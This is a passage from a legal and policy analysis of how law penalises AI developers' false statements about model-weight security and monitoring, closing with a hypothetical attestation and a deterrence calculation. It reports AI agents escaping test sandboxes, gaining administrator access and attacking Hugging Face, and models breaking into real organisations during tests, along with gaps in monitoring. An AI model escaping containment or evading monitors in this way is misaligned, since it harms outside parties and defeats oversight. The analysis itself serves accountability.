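The allegations nevertheless resemble an SB 53 case. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. If that is true, a statement that only a few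 named employees could reach those systems would have been wrong, and its signer may never have considered that an agent could gain access.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI instead stonewalled, answering the subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

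Bonta had practical reasons to rely on the older law. It has no good-faith exemption and does not require a link to a disaster on the scale SB 53 covers. A statement counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the speaker believed it. The state is seeking the older law's $2,500 penalty from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each person deceived as a violation, the penalty for deceiving 400 people would match SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The older law also allows the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models.

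Four non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same law a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the companies has a realistic plan to control its models, and relies heavily on statements by the companies' executives about the danger. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, so the non-profits may have to prove that the companies' conduct caused them such a loss before a judge considers the rest of their case. They are seeking an injunction and could not collect SB 53's penalties even if they proved a violation.

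### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it closely follows California's law: it uses the same computing threshold, requires developers to publish a framework, and bans materially false or misleading statements. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

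New York assigns oversight of AI developers to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already collects yearly cybersecurity certifications from banks and insurers. The RAISE Act does not itself require developers to sign a similar certification, but the department knows how to draft one and how to penalise companies that sign it falsely, and it may ask developers for one.

Under the California and New York laws, a state will probably learn that a framework misdescribes a developer's security only if an employee reports it, something goes wrong, or the attorney general issues a subpoena. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. An auditor who tried to copy a file would have discovered the missing two-person block in an afternoon, while one who only read the framework and interviewed managers would probably have reported that the block existed. How much the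 Illinois audits improve weight security will depend on whether auditors have to test controls, as the FTC's order required Drizly's assessor to do.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override all three state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general objected in a letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the provision out. When announcing the OpenAI subpoena, California Attorney General Bonta's office said he had opposed the federal government's "first, second, and third attempts" to prevent state regulation (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney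 General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The order set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so California's SB 53 stays enforceable unless Congress overrides it or a judge strikes it down.

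A federal override of state AI laws might weaken SB 53 more than Bonta's lawsuit. The ban proposed in 2025 exempted laws that treat AI like any other business. The unfair competition law behind Bonta's lawsuit would probably qualify, since it also covers businesses such as car dealers and gyms.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to protect their models as well as to tell the truth about them. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so a developer with poor defences can break the law without having made any claim about them. The Act's preamble mentions model theft and suggests securing the weights.

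A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out this duty in more detail. Companies that sign its security chapter commit to defining which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders. Testing a company's claim to meet one of RAND's security levels requires that definition, among other details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

#### Answering the Commission

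Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a provider. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the Commission asks how many people can copy a model's weights, and the developer carelessly answers 20 when the number is 200, the Commission can hold it liable without finding an intent to lie, a deceived customer or an injured investor. An incomplete answer can also make the developer liable. The developer remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers wrote it.

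The Commission gained the power to impose these fines on 2 August 2026, and that month it sent requests about security practices. Article 101 penalises misleading replies to formal requests under Article 91. These requests must state their legal basis and warn of the possible fine, so a developer can tell from the letter whether the inquiry is informal or could lead to a fine of 3% of its turnover. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer for a misleading answer yet.

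The Commission's role here is closer to a pre-training reviewer's than anything in the American state laws, because it asks a developer a specific question and the developer is liable for the answer. But the developer does not have to volunteer information, so the Commission has to know what to ask.

### Before the training run

None of these laws requires a developer to state anything about its security just before it starts training. In California, the duty that comes closest to a signed account of a particular model is the transparency report, which a developer owes only when it deploys the model. By then the weights may have existed for months. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that large developers must include in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the steps they took to follow their framework. A model kept for internal use might never need such a report, although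 large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

A large developer's framework applies at all times, including the week before a run. But it describes the company's general approach, and the company could write it before choosing the data centre that will hold its next model. A reviewer who wanted to know whether that building's access list was accurate would have to ask the developer. The developer could decline to answer, but it would risk a penalty if it answered falsely about its compliance with the framework.

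The European rules apply before a model is released. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. According to the Act's preamble, companies can know this before training ends because they reserve computing power in advance. The notification concerns the size of the training run and does not have to describe how the company will guard the weights. Companies that signed the code must also have a safety and security framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission.

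The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, which supports applying the security duty from then on. A developer might object that the Act defines a provider partly as someone who puts a model on the European market, and a model still in training is not on any market. Refusing to answer the Commission on that ground would be risky for a company that already sells other models in Europe. But a developer that has released nothing there could train its first large model without having to answer.

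## What AI developers have said about their own security

Before any American law required them to, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all described how they protect their model weights. Most of these descriptions are in safety frameworks, documents that explain how a company will manage dangerous abilities in its models. Some of the wording is precise enough for a court to test, but some is too vague to be of much use to a plaintiff.

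### Facts, promises and general assurances

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. The company states that it encrypts unreleased model weights in storage and in transit, and controls access to them with multi-factor login, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. It also states that it runs models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

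Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives more detail. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's name for a set of protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. An employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

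Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in more general terms. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) presents most security measures as examples of what a given level "may include". The table sorts typical phrases from the three companies. Anthropic's promise comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework.

| Developer | Specific present fact | Promise | General assurance |
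|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | To assess the framework "at least once every 12 months" | "Access is tightly managed" |
| Anthropic | "5.2% of Anthropic employees work on security and security-adjacent roles" | To "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Its standard is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" |
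| Google DeepMind | Google's security infrastructure is "subject to penetration testing" | To review the framework "at least once a year" | "state-of-the-art security mitigations" |

The SolarWinds ruling suggests that statements of specific, present fact are the most likely to support a fraud claim. The judge let the SEC proceed over statements about passwords and access rights, and the closest equivalents here are the statements that a second person must approve access to the weights. If a team at either company could routinely copy unreleased weights without that approval, and the responsible executive knew, the case would look much like the one against SolarWinds. A single forgotten account would not be enough, and Anthropic disclosed in the same report that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

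A false detail must also be material. OpenAI lists "27/7/365" incident response among its defences, which is impossible but would mislead nobody.

A judge who followed the SolarWinds ruling would probably treat "tightly managed" and "state-of-the-art" as puffery. Google DeepMind has therefore taken on less legal risk in its framework than OpenAI has, although Google DeepMind's security may well be better.

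The document that contains a promise matters because California can penalise a large developer for breaking its SB 53 framework, even if the developer meant to keep its word. OpenAI's promise in the table is in such a framework. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it protects model weights, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, the attorney general would have to argue that the company had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

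xAI's framework is among the twelve company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a research organisation that tests AI models. In a draft from February 2025, xAI wrote that it intended to adopt security standards sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its model Grok. In the August version it wrote that it had implemented such standards. That edit turned a promise into a statement of present fact. Whether the defences would actually stop such a thief is a matter of judgement, but under the FTC's approach xAI would need a reasonable basis for saying so, such as the results of a realistic test.

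### Who decides whether the company has complied

All three companies whose phrases appear in the table do most of the judging themselves. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety policy, says that an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders "can approve or reject" the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework overlaps with the document OpenAI wrote for regulators.

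At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy when it is unclear. Roughly once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review, which covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". In some circumstances it must also show outside experts its risk assessments with few or no redactions and let them publish their views.

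Google DeepMind gave itself the most discretion over security. For its thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", RAND's second level with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But it can continue with a dangerous model if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". It can base that assessment on whether the protection matches what other companies give similar models, so it could accept weaker security because its rivals had. It also says it follows RAND's goals and principles rather than RAND's specific measures, so outsiders cannot use those measures to check whether it has reached a given level.

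The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* rated this version an improvement, partly because of the higher security level, but criticised the company's reliance on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

This kind of clause makes a plaintiff's case harder to prove, because a company's judgement that its security is adequate is an opinion. A reviewer who wants a statement that can be proved false should ask for the facts behind the judgement.

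### How Anthropic's security standard changed

Anthropic has published its policy changes in more detail than most companies, which is partly why outsiders have been able to criticise them closely.

#### Before ASL-3 took effect

In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3 and called the descriptions "non-binding", according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The plans included an approval system for access to model weights, which Anthropic later reported it had built, and fake model weights to catch intruders.

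In the same entry, Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short of its first policy in several small ways, such as completing one round of model tests three days late. The new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The change may have been sensible, since Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests, but it also shows that a company can loosen its own deadline after missing it.

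#### The insider exclusion

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote defining which attackers ASL-3 had to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended version excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access to them. An engineer who can ask for two hours on such a server counts, even if he knows nothing about hacking. The standard therefore did not cover theft by the employees best placed to steal the weights. It also did not cover state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups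 with comparable abilities.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that ASL-3 was meant to prevent large numbers of people from getting help with weapons. It thought a trick that bypassed the model's safeguards was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. For models that could speed up AI research, it thought the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is weaker because a rival government would have an obvious reason to steal a model that accelerates research.

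The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic could not have met the standard as previously worded. No public evidence shows this, and a company might well clarify a standard just before it has to apply it. Anthropic also published and explained the change, which makes it hard to call deceptive. Its two-party approval system still gives some protection against insiders.

A reader who saw only the sentence "we have activated ASL-3" could still badly overestimate the protection. If Anthropic had repeated that sentence to a reviewer without the footnote, the reviewer might reasonably have assumed the protection extended to attacks by a dishonest engineer.

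#### Does a cloud company's executive count as an insider?

The footnote also caused a dispute with Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he pointed out that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams while storing its weights in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He argued that if senior executives at one of those companies approved a theft, their staff would have physical access to the machines. He put the chance that any of the three would try this within a year at about 6%, but objected that the policy made a specific promise with no exception for these companies.

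Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that ASL-3 applied to every cloud environment and that the company had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the threat was outside the policy's scope because people with access at a cloud provider also counted as insiders. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people as insiders, while other readers thought the exclusion covered 50 to 100.

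Karnofsky said that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, although the policy refers to systems that process the weights. He wrote that he was "not sure (even after asking around) why this is worded the way it is". He was still not convinced that his reading was the unusual one, but offered to push for clearer text.

Habryka had the better argument about the wording, since readers would ordinarily take a company's promise to resist corporate spies to cover spies at the companies that hold its servers. That would not make the promise fraudulent, because an executive who sincerely read "insider" as Karnofsky did would lack scienter. The FTC could still object to the wording, but only if the claim mattered to customers.

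#### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic opened its May 2025 policy by describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. On 24 February 2026, it replaced that policy with a version that separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because careful developers might fall behind and leave the least careful ones to set the pace.

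The company moved its detailed security plans to a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the July 2026 version of the policy, it describes the goals in such roadmaps as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will grade its own progress toward them. It also stopped listing required controls for future models because it found such lists "overly rigid".

Anthropic still firmly commits to maintaining protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and to delaying development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. But a plaintiff who alleged that Anthropic had trained a more capable model without better security would now have much less to cite.

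The rewritten policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the security measures in place on a stated date. Anthropic must then keep its practices in line with that description or report noteworthy deviations. Since July 2026, it has had to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. The reports give a plaintiff specific claims about the present to check, and sharing them internally makes it more likely that someone at the company knew if a claim was false. The new policy may therefore be easier to enforce through the law on false statements, even though it promises less than the old one.

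Before the rewrite, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* had asked what a commitment means "if it can be walked back without public scrutiny". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had a defined process for changes. The board must approve each change, but the company that made the promise controls the process. An outside party that wanted a fixed promise would have to put it in a contract.

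### What happened when security failed

#### OpenAI in 2023

In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a staff discussion forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and the executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

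This does not appear to have contradicted anything specific that OpenAI had said. The company had not yet published a safety framework, and when it and other developers promised the White House that July to invest in protecting unreleased weights, they were promising future work. OpenAI kept quiet about the breach, but it probably had no duty to disclose it.

After the breach, OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security. If OpenAI had been telling investors at the time that its secrets were well protected, investors might have used the memo much as the SEC used Timothy Brown's slides, although a memo from one worried employee is weaker evidence than warnings written by a security chief like Brown.

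#### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published its framework about six weeks before its agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The most obvious sentence to compare with the attack is the one about running models in sandboxes with restricted egress (limits on traffic leaving the network).

The attack does not prove that sentence false. A sandbox that fails is still a sandbox, "restricted" does not mean "blocked", and "by default" allows for exceptions. The sentence would have been false if OpenAI had routinely run models with open internet access. Checking this would require knowing how OpenAI had configured its test systems in May, before the attack, and how many exceptions it made.

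OpenAI's monitoring claim may be more vulnerable. In its May framework, it wrote that "environments are continuously monitored". On 18 August, it acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring of models had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. The two statements conflict if "monitored" meant that OpenAI watched what its models did, but not if it meant ordinary network monitoring, such as logging who connects to a server. Either reading is plausible because the framework passage is about security for frontier models.

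Nothing in the August post suggests that whoever approved the May sentence knew it might mislead. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI overstated its monitoring and containment, and the court may have to decide what readers would have understood.

OpenAI also used the August post to announce new security measures:

- It had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run remained on hold.
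- It required stronger isolation for any software written by a model.
- It designed its network controls so that breaking into one program would not be enough to reach the internet.
- It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests in which models at or above a certain capability use tools.

If the monitoring system raises an alarm about a serious breach, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work.

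These claims are much easier to check than those in the May framework, so OpenAI took on more legal risk by being more open. It worded them fairly carefully, writing that it had "started implementing" the stronger requirements and that many tasks involving its new model, Astra, were still paused because they did not yet meet those requirements. This is a useful example for anyone writing a security statement, because "we require X" can be true even when X is only partly in place.

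In another post that summer, OpenAI went further and wrote that it had "implemented universal monitoring" across all uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation. One unmonitored test from that period would make this statement false, though the falsehood would probably not be material if the test was trivial.

The attack also exposed gaps in OpenAI's rules. The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 version did not yet specify what the company would do when a model reached "Critical", its highest level of danger. OpenAI therefore could not be accused of breaking a rule about how to handle such a model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Astra might already have reached "Critical" for cyberattacks, and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

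#### Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. It paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models and tightened its requirements for the firms that run the tests, according to *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance.

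Anthropic's claims about ASL-3 mostly concern the theft of weights, so the break-ins do not contradict them. The company's limits on outgoing data, for example, apply to the systems that store the weights. A model can attack a website from a test environment without anyone copying its weights.

The closest earlier statement is in the 2025 report, where Anthropic wrote that third-party partners must implement equivalent security controls, including separation between systems. Its examples concerned partners that host its models for customers, so the statement may not have covered outside testers. If it did, and Anthropic had let a tester run a test without that separation, the statement would have been wrong. Even then, a mistake in setting up a test is weak evidence of what Anthropic believed when it wrote the report.

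### New commitments and questions since September 2026

#### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators have long required them from the operators of nuclear plants and railways.

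Google DeepMind already writes safety cases for its most dangerous models, but only before it releases them or uses them internally in high-risk ways. It exempts "further development". Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would write the safety case earlier, when it has spent less money and could more easily stop. This is still only a proposal, and no American law appears to require a safety case.

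The timing would also affect what a developer could truthfully say about its weights. Partway through a training run, partly trained weights already exist, so the developer could say who has access to them now instead of who will have access later.

A safety case's conclusion that continuing is acceptably safe is also an opinion, but the evidence for it would be easier to check. If a developer cited a test in which it kept attackers away from its weights, its statement would be false if the test had failed or had never happened. A safety case would give a reviewer more legal protection if the signer vouched for each piece of evidence separately.

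#### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

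A signatory that never appointed an auditor would break the accord without penalty, but it could face liability if it told investors or customers that it had appointed one.

A lie to the auditor would be harder to punish, because a firm the developer hired under a voluntary accord would probably not count as a federal auditor. If Clayton's office asked for the auditor's findings, the general ban on lying to the federal government might apply.

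#### Senator Hawley's inquiry

Also in September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. The inquiry does not appear to have produced any published findings.

The general ban on false statements applies to a congressional investigation only if it is conducted under the authority of a committee, a subcommittee or another body of Congress. Hawley chairs a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In *United States v. Mitchell* (1989), the Fourth Circuit held that the obstruction statute does not require a committee to have formally authorised the inquiry beforehand. A company that received a letter from Hawley would be unwise to assume it was only personal correspondence.

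If OpenAI answered after the attack by repeating that it runs its models in sandboxes with restricted egress, the person who approved the answer would know how the sandbox had failed and could not easily claim to have relied on the May framework.

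## A pre-training security attestation tested against each case

No court appears to have ruled on a pre-training attestation, so developers have no direct precedent for the consequences of signing a false one. The closest substitute is to compare existing cases and then apply the same laws to a hypothetical attestation.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who received the statement | Form | State of mind required | Breach required? | Who may sue | Result | Individual liable? |
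|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC v. SolarWinds | Customers and investors | Web page | Knowledge or recklessness; negligence for some claims | No | SEC | Dismissed, no penalty | Security chief sued, no finding |
| SolarWinds investors | Customers and investors | The same web page | Knowledge or recklessness | No, but a loss is | Buyers of the shares | $26 million settlement | Security chief sued, no finding |
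| Alphabet investors | Investors | Quarterly reports | Knowledge or recklessness | No, but a loss is | Buyers of the shares | $350 million settlement | No finding |
| Uber's security chief | FTC | Statements during an inquiry | Corrupt intent for obstruction; knowledge of the felony for misprision | Only for misprision | Federal prosecutors | Probation, $50,000 fine | Convicted |
| Drizly | Consumers | Privacy policy | None | No | FTC | 20-year order, no fine | Chief executive bound by the order |
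| Aerojet | Army and other agencies | Table of controls | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness | No | Justice Department or a whistleblower | $9 million settlement | No |
| Georgia Tech | Pentagon | Security score | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness | No | Justice Department or a whistleblower | $875,000 settlement | No |
| Danielle Hillmer | Agencies and their assessors | Claims in a cloud security review | Intent to defraud | No | Federal prosecutors | Untried as of January 2026 | Charged |
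| National Securities | New York's financial regulator | Yearly certification | None | No | The regulator | $3 million penalty | No |
| California v. OpenAI | The public | Public assurances | None | No | Attorney general, or anyone who lost money | Pending | None named |

Liability almost never requires a breach, but most of these false statements came to light through a breach or a leak. When there was no break-in, the false statement was usually found by someone with inside access. Employees exposed Aerojet and Georgia Tech, and New York's regulator found Robinhood's faulty certification in a routine examination. If nobody has stolen the weights, a false attestation about their security would probably stay hidden unless an employee reported it or the reviewer had inside access.

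The payments depend more on how much money the deceived people had at stake than on how dangerous the falsehood was. Alphabet paid $350 million over a flaw in a social network that few people used, while Aerojet paid $9 million over its protection of missile data. Drizly, which lost the records of 2.5 million people, paid no fine.

Violations with heavier penalties are mostly harder to prove. Sullivan faced prison only because prosecutors could prove a corrupt purpose. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, but it usually cannot fine a first offender. The main exception is New York's regulator, which collects millions of dollars without proving that anyone meant to deceive it.

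Only two people in the table were bound by a judgment or an order. Sullivan had approved false statements himself. Drizly's chief executive had merely run a company that neglected security, and he agreed to his order in a settlement, so his case is weak evidence of how a court would treat an executive who contested the case.

### Five sentences, two of them false

Suppose that a large frontier developer with listed shares is about to start a training run, and that its security chief signs this:

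1. "We are deeply committed to protecting our model weights."
2. "We believe our defences would stop a well-funded criminal group."
3. "During the run, we will log every attempt to copy the weights."
4. "Only 40 named staff can log in to the servers that will hold the weights."
5. "On 11 January an outside firm tried 12 ways of copying a large test file off those servers, and none worked."

The first sentence is puffery, the second an opinion and the third a promise, so all three would be hard to attack as fraud. That leaves the headcount and the copying test, which an outsider with the right access could check in a day.

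Now suppose that both claims are false. 65 people can log in, and the signer took the figure of 40 from a six-month-old document without checking it. The outside firm got the test file out by three of the 12 routes it tried, and she had read its report. She therefore made a careless mistake about the headcount but lied about the test result.

She might send the attestation to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in confidence and without payment, or the company might post it on its website.

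| Law | Confidential federal filing | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Test result: yes. Headcount: no | Normally neither |
| Obstruction | Unlikely unless a proceeding is open | Unlikely |
| Securities fraud | Neither, unless the company cites the review to investors | Test result: yes. Headcount: perhaps |
| FTC deception | Probably neither | Both, if customers care |
| False Claims Act | Neither, because no payment depends on it | Neither, unless an agency relied on it when buying |
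| SB 53 | Possibly both | Probably both |

The general ban on lying to the federal government is the obvious charge for the confidential version of the attestation. The signer knew the test had failed, and the result could have influenced the reviewer. The careless headcount is not a crime, because prosecutors must show that she knew it was false. The FTC's open inquiry into AI companies could count as the pending proceeding that an obstruction charge requires, but only if she knew the attestation was likely to reach the FTC and meant it to mislead the agency.

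If the Pentagon had made the same attestation a condition of a contract, the False Claims Act would cover the test result. It might also cover the headcount, if a jury found copying an old figure reckless.

SB 53's good-faith exemption would not protect someone who copied an old number without checking it, but the law would still be hard to apply. Even if its ban on false statements covers a confidential filing, the attorney general would have to learn of the filing and connect it to catastrophic risk or to the developer's framework. The developer could also cite *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), in which the Supreme Court barred patients from suing under state law over a consultant's alleged lies to the Food and Drug Administration, because the agency had its own powers to punish fraud against it. California could answer that the Center has no such powers. No court seems to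 have decided this question for AI.

Posting the attestation online changes nearly every answer. Investors and the SEC could sue over the test result. The SEC might also sue over the headcount if the company was selling shares at the time, because some SEC claims require only negligence. The FTC would not need to prove that the signer was at fault for either sentence. Prosecutors would mostly lose the criminal charge, because a web page written for customers is not ordinarily a statement in a federal matter. The page would become such a statement if the security chief emailed the Center a link to it in answer to the Center's questions.

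Filing the attestation confidentially therefore replaces the risk of several civil suits with the risk of one criminal charge. This helps the developer most when the headcount is wrong through carelessness. Only a California statute with a $1 million ceiling might then apply, even though a careless error misleads the reviewer as badly as a lie would.

### When does a lie pay?

Since Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, economists have analysed deterrence by comparing the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose the false test result lets the developer start training early, the head start is worth $50 million, and the chance of detection is 20%. The penalty then has to exceed $250 million to deter the lie, because 20% of $250 million is $50 million.

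SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost of one violation is $200,000, or 0.4% of the $50 million gain. Even if the state were certain to catch the lie, the developer would still come out $49 million ahead. For penalties to reach $250 million, the attorney general would have to prove 250 violations of SB 53, or 100,000 violations of the older consumer law at $2,500 each.

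Courts can also order a wrongdoer to hand over its gains, and Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices, the Associated Press reported. Repayment alone has a limited deterrent effect, because a developer with a one-in-five chance of being caught would keep the money four times out of five. The table shows the penalty needed for a $50 million gain, with and without repayment.

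| Chance of detection | Penalty needed | Penalty needed on top of repaying the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $950 million |
| 20% | $250 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
| 80% | $62.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 100% | $50 million | None |

Federal criminal law is a stronger deterrent than SB 53 but still not strong enough. Under 18 U.S.C. 3571, a judge can fine an offender up to twice the gain from the crime if a jury finds the size of the gain. The maximum fine here would be $100 million, which deters the lie only if the chance of detection is above 50%.

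Two of the penalties in this body of law are large enough to pass the threshold. One is Alphabet's $350 million settlement with investors, but a developer would face a suit like that only if its share price fell when the truth came out. The other is the European Commission's fine of up to 3% of turnover for a misleading answer, though a false statement to an American reviewer would not trigger it. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and Zvi puts its third quarter at $16.8 billion. The maximum fine on those nine months alone would be about $1 billion.

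#### What the sum leaves out

The $50 million figure is an assumption and may well be too low. At its average rate for the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $50 million in revenue about every 13 hours, and an amount equal to SB 53's maximum penalty about every 16 minutes. Existing models still sell while training is delayed, so a month's delay costs much less than a month's revenue. But if a head start on a new model were worth $500 million, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter a false attestation, at the same chance of detection.

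The calculation also assumes that detection always leads to punishment. A prosecutor who discovers the false test result still has to prove that the signer had read the firm's report. If prosecutors succeed half the time, the chance of punishment falls from 20% to 10% and the necessary penalty doubles to $500 million.

The calculation leaves out harm to other people. A penalty just above the developer's gain is too small if the lie exposes everyone else to a larger loss. Suppose the three open routes add one percentage point to the chance of a theft that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, twice what the developer gained. In a filing that the Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes in its suit, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for insurers to underwrite, so $10 billion may not be too high an estimate.

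The company must also be able to pay the penalty. By Zvi's estimate, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and could easily pay $250 million. A start-up that had spent all its money on its first frontier model might go bankrupt instead, and the threat of a penalty it could not pay would not deter it.

The biggest omission is the signer's own incentives. The company gains $50 million from the lie, but she might gain a bonus of, say, $200,000, and she could go to prison for up to five years if convicted in federal court. Lying can therefore be a terrible choice for her even when it benefits the company. Sullivan was not sent to prison, but his judge warned that the next defendant would be.

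Lastly, this calculation applies to someone who weighs the consequences before making a claim. It applies much less to the headcount, which was wrong because nobody checked it. A $250 million penalty for honest errors would make companies check more carefully, but it would also make them say as little as possible.

### Will companies just write vaguer statements?

Google DeepMind already does this. A lawyer who had read the SolarWinds ruling would keep the first sentence of the hypothetical attestation and cut the last two.

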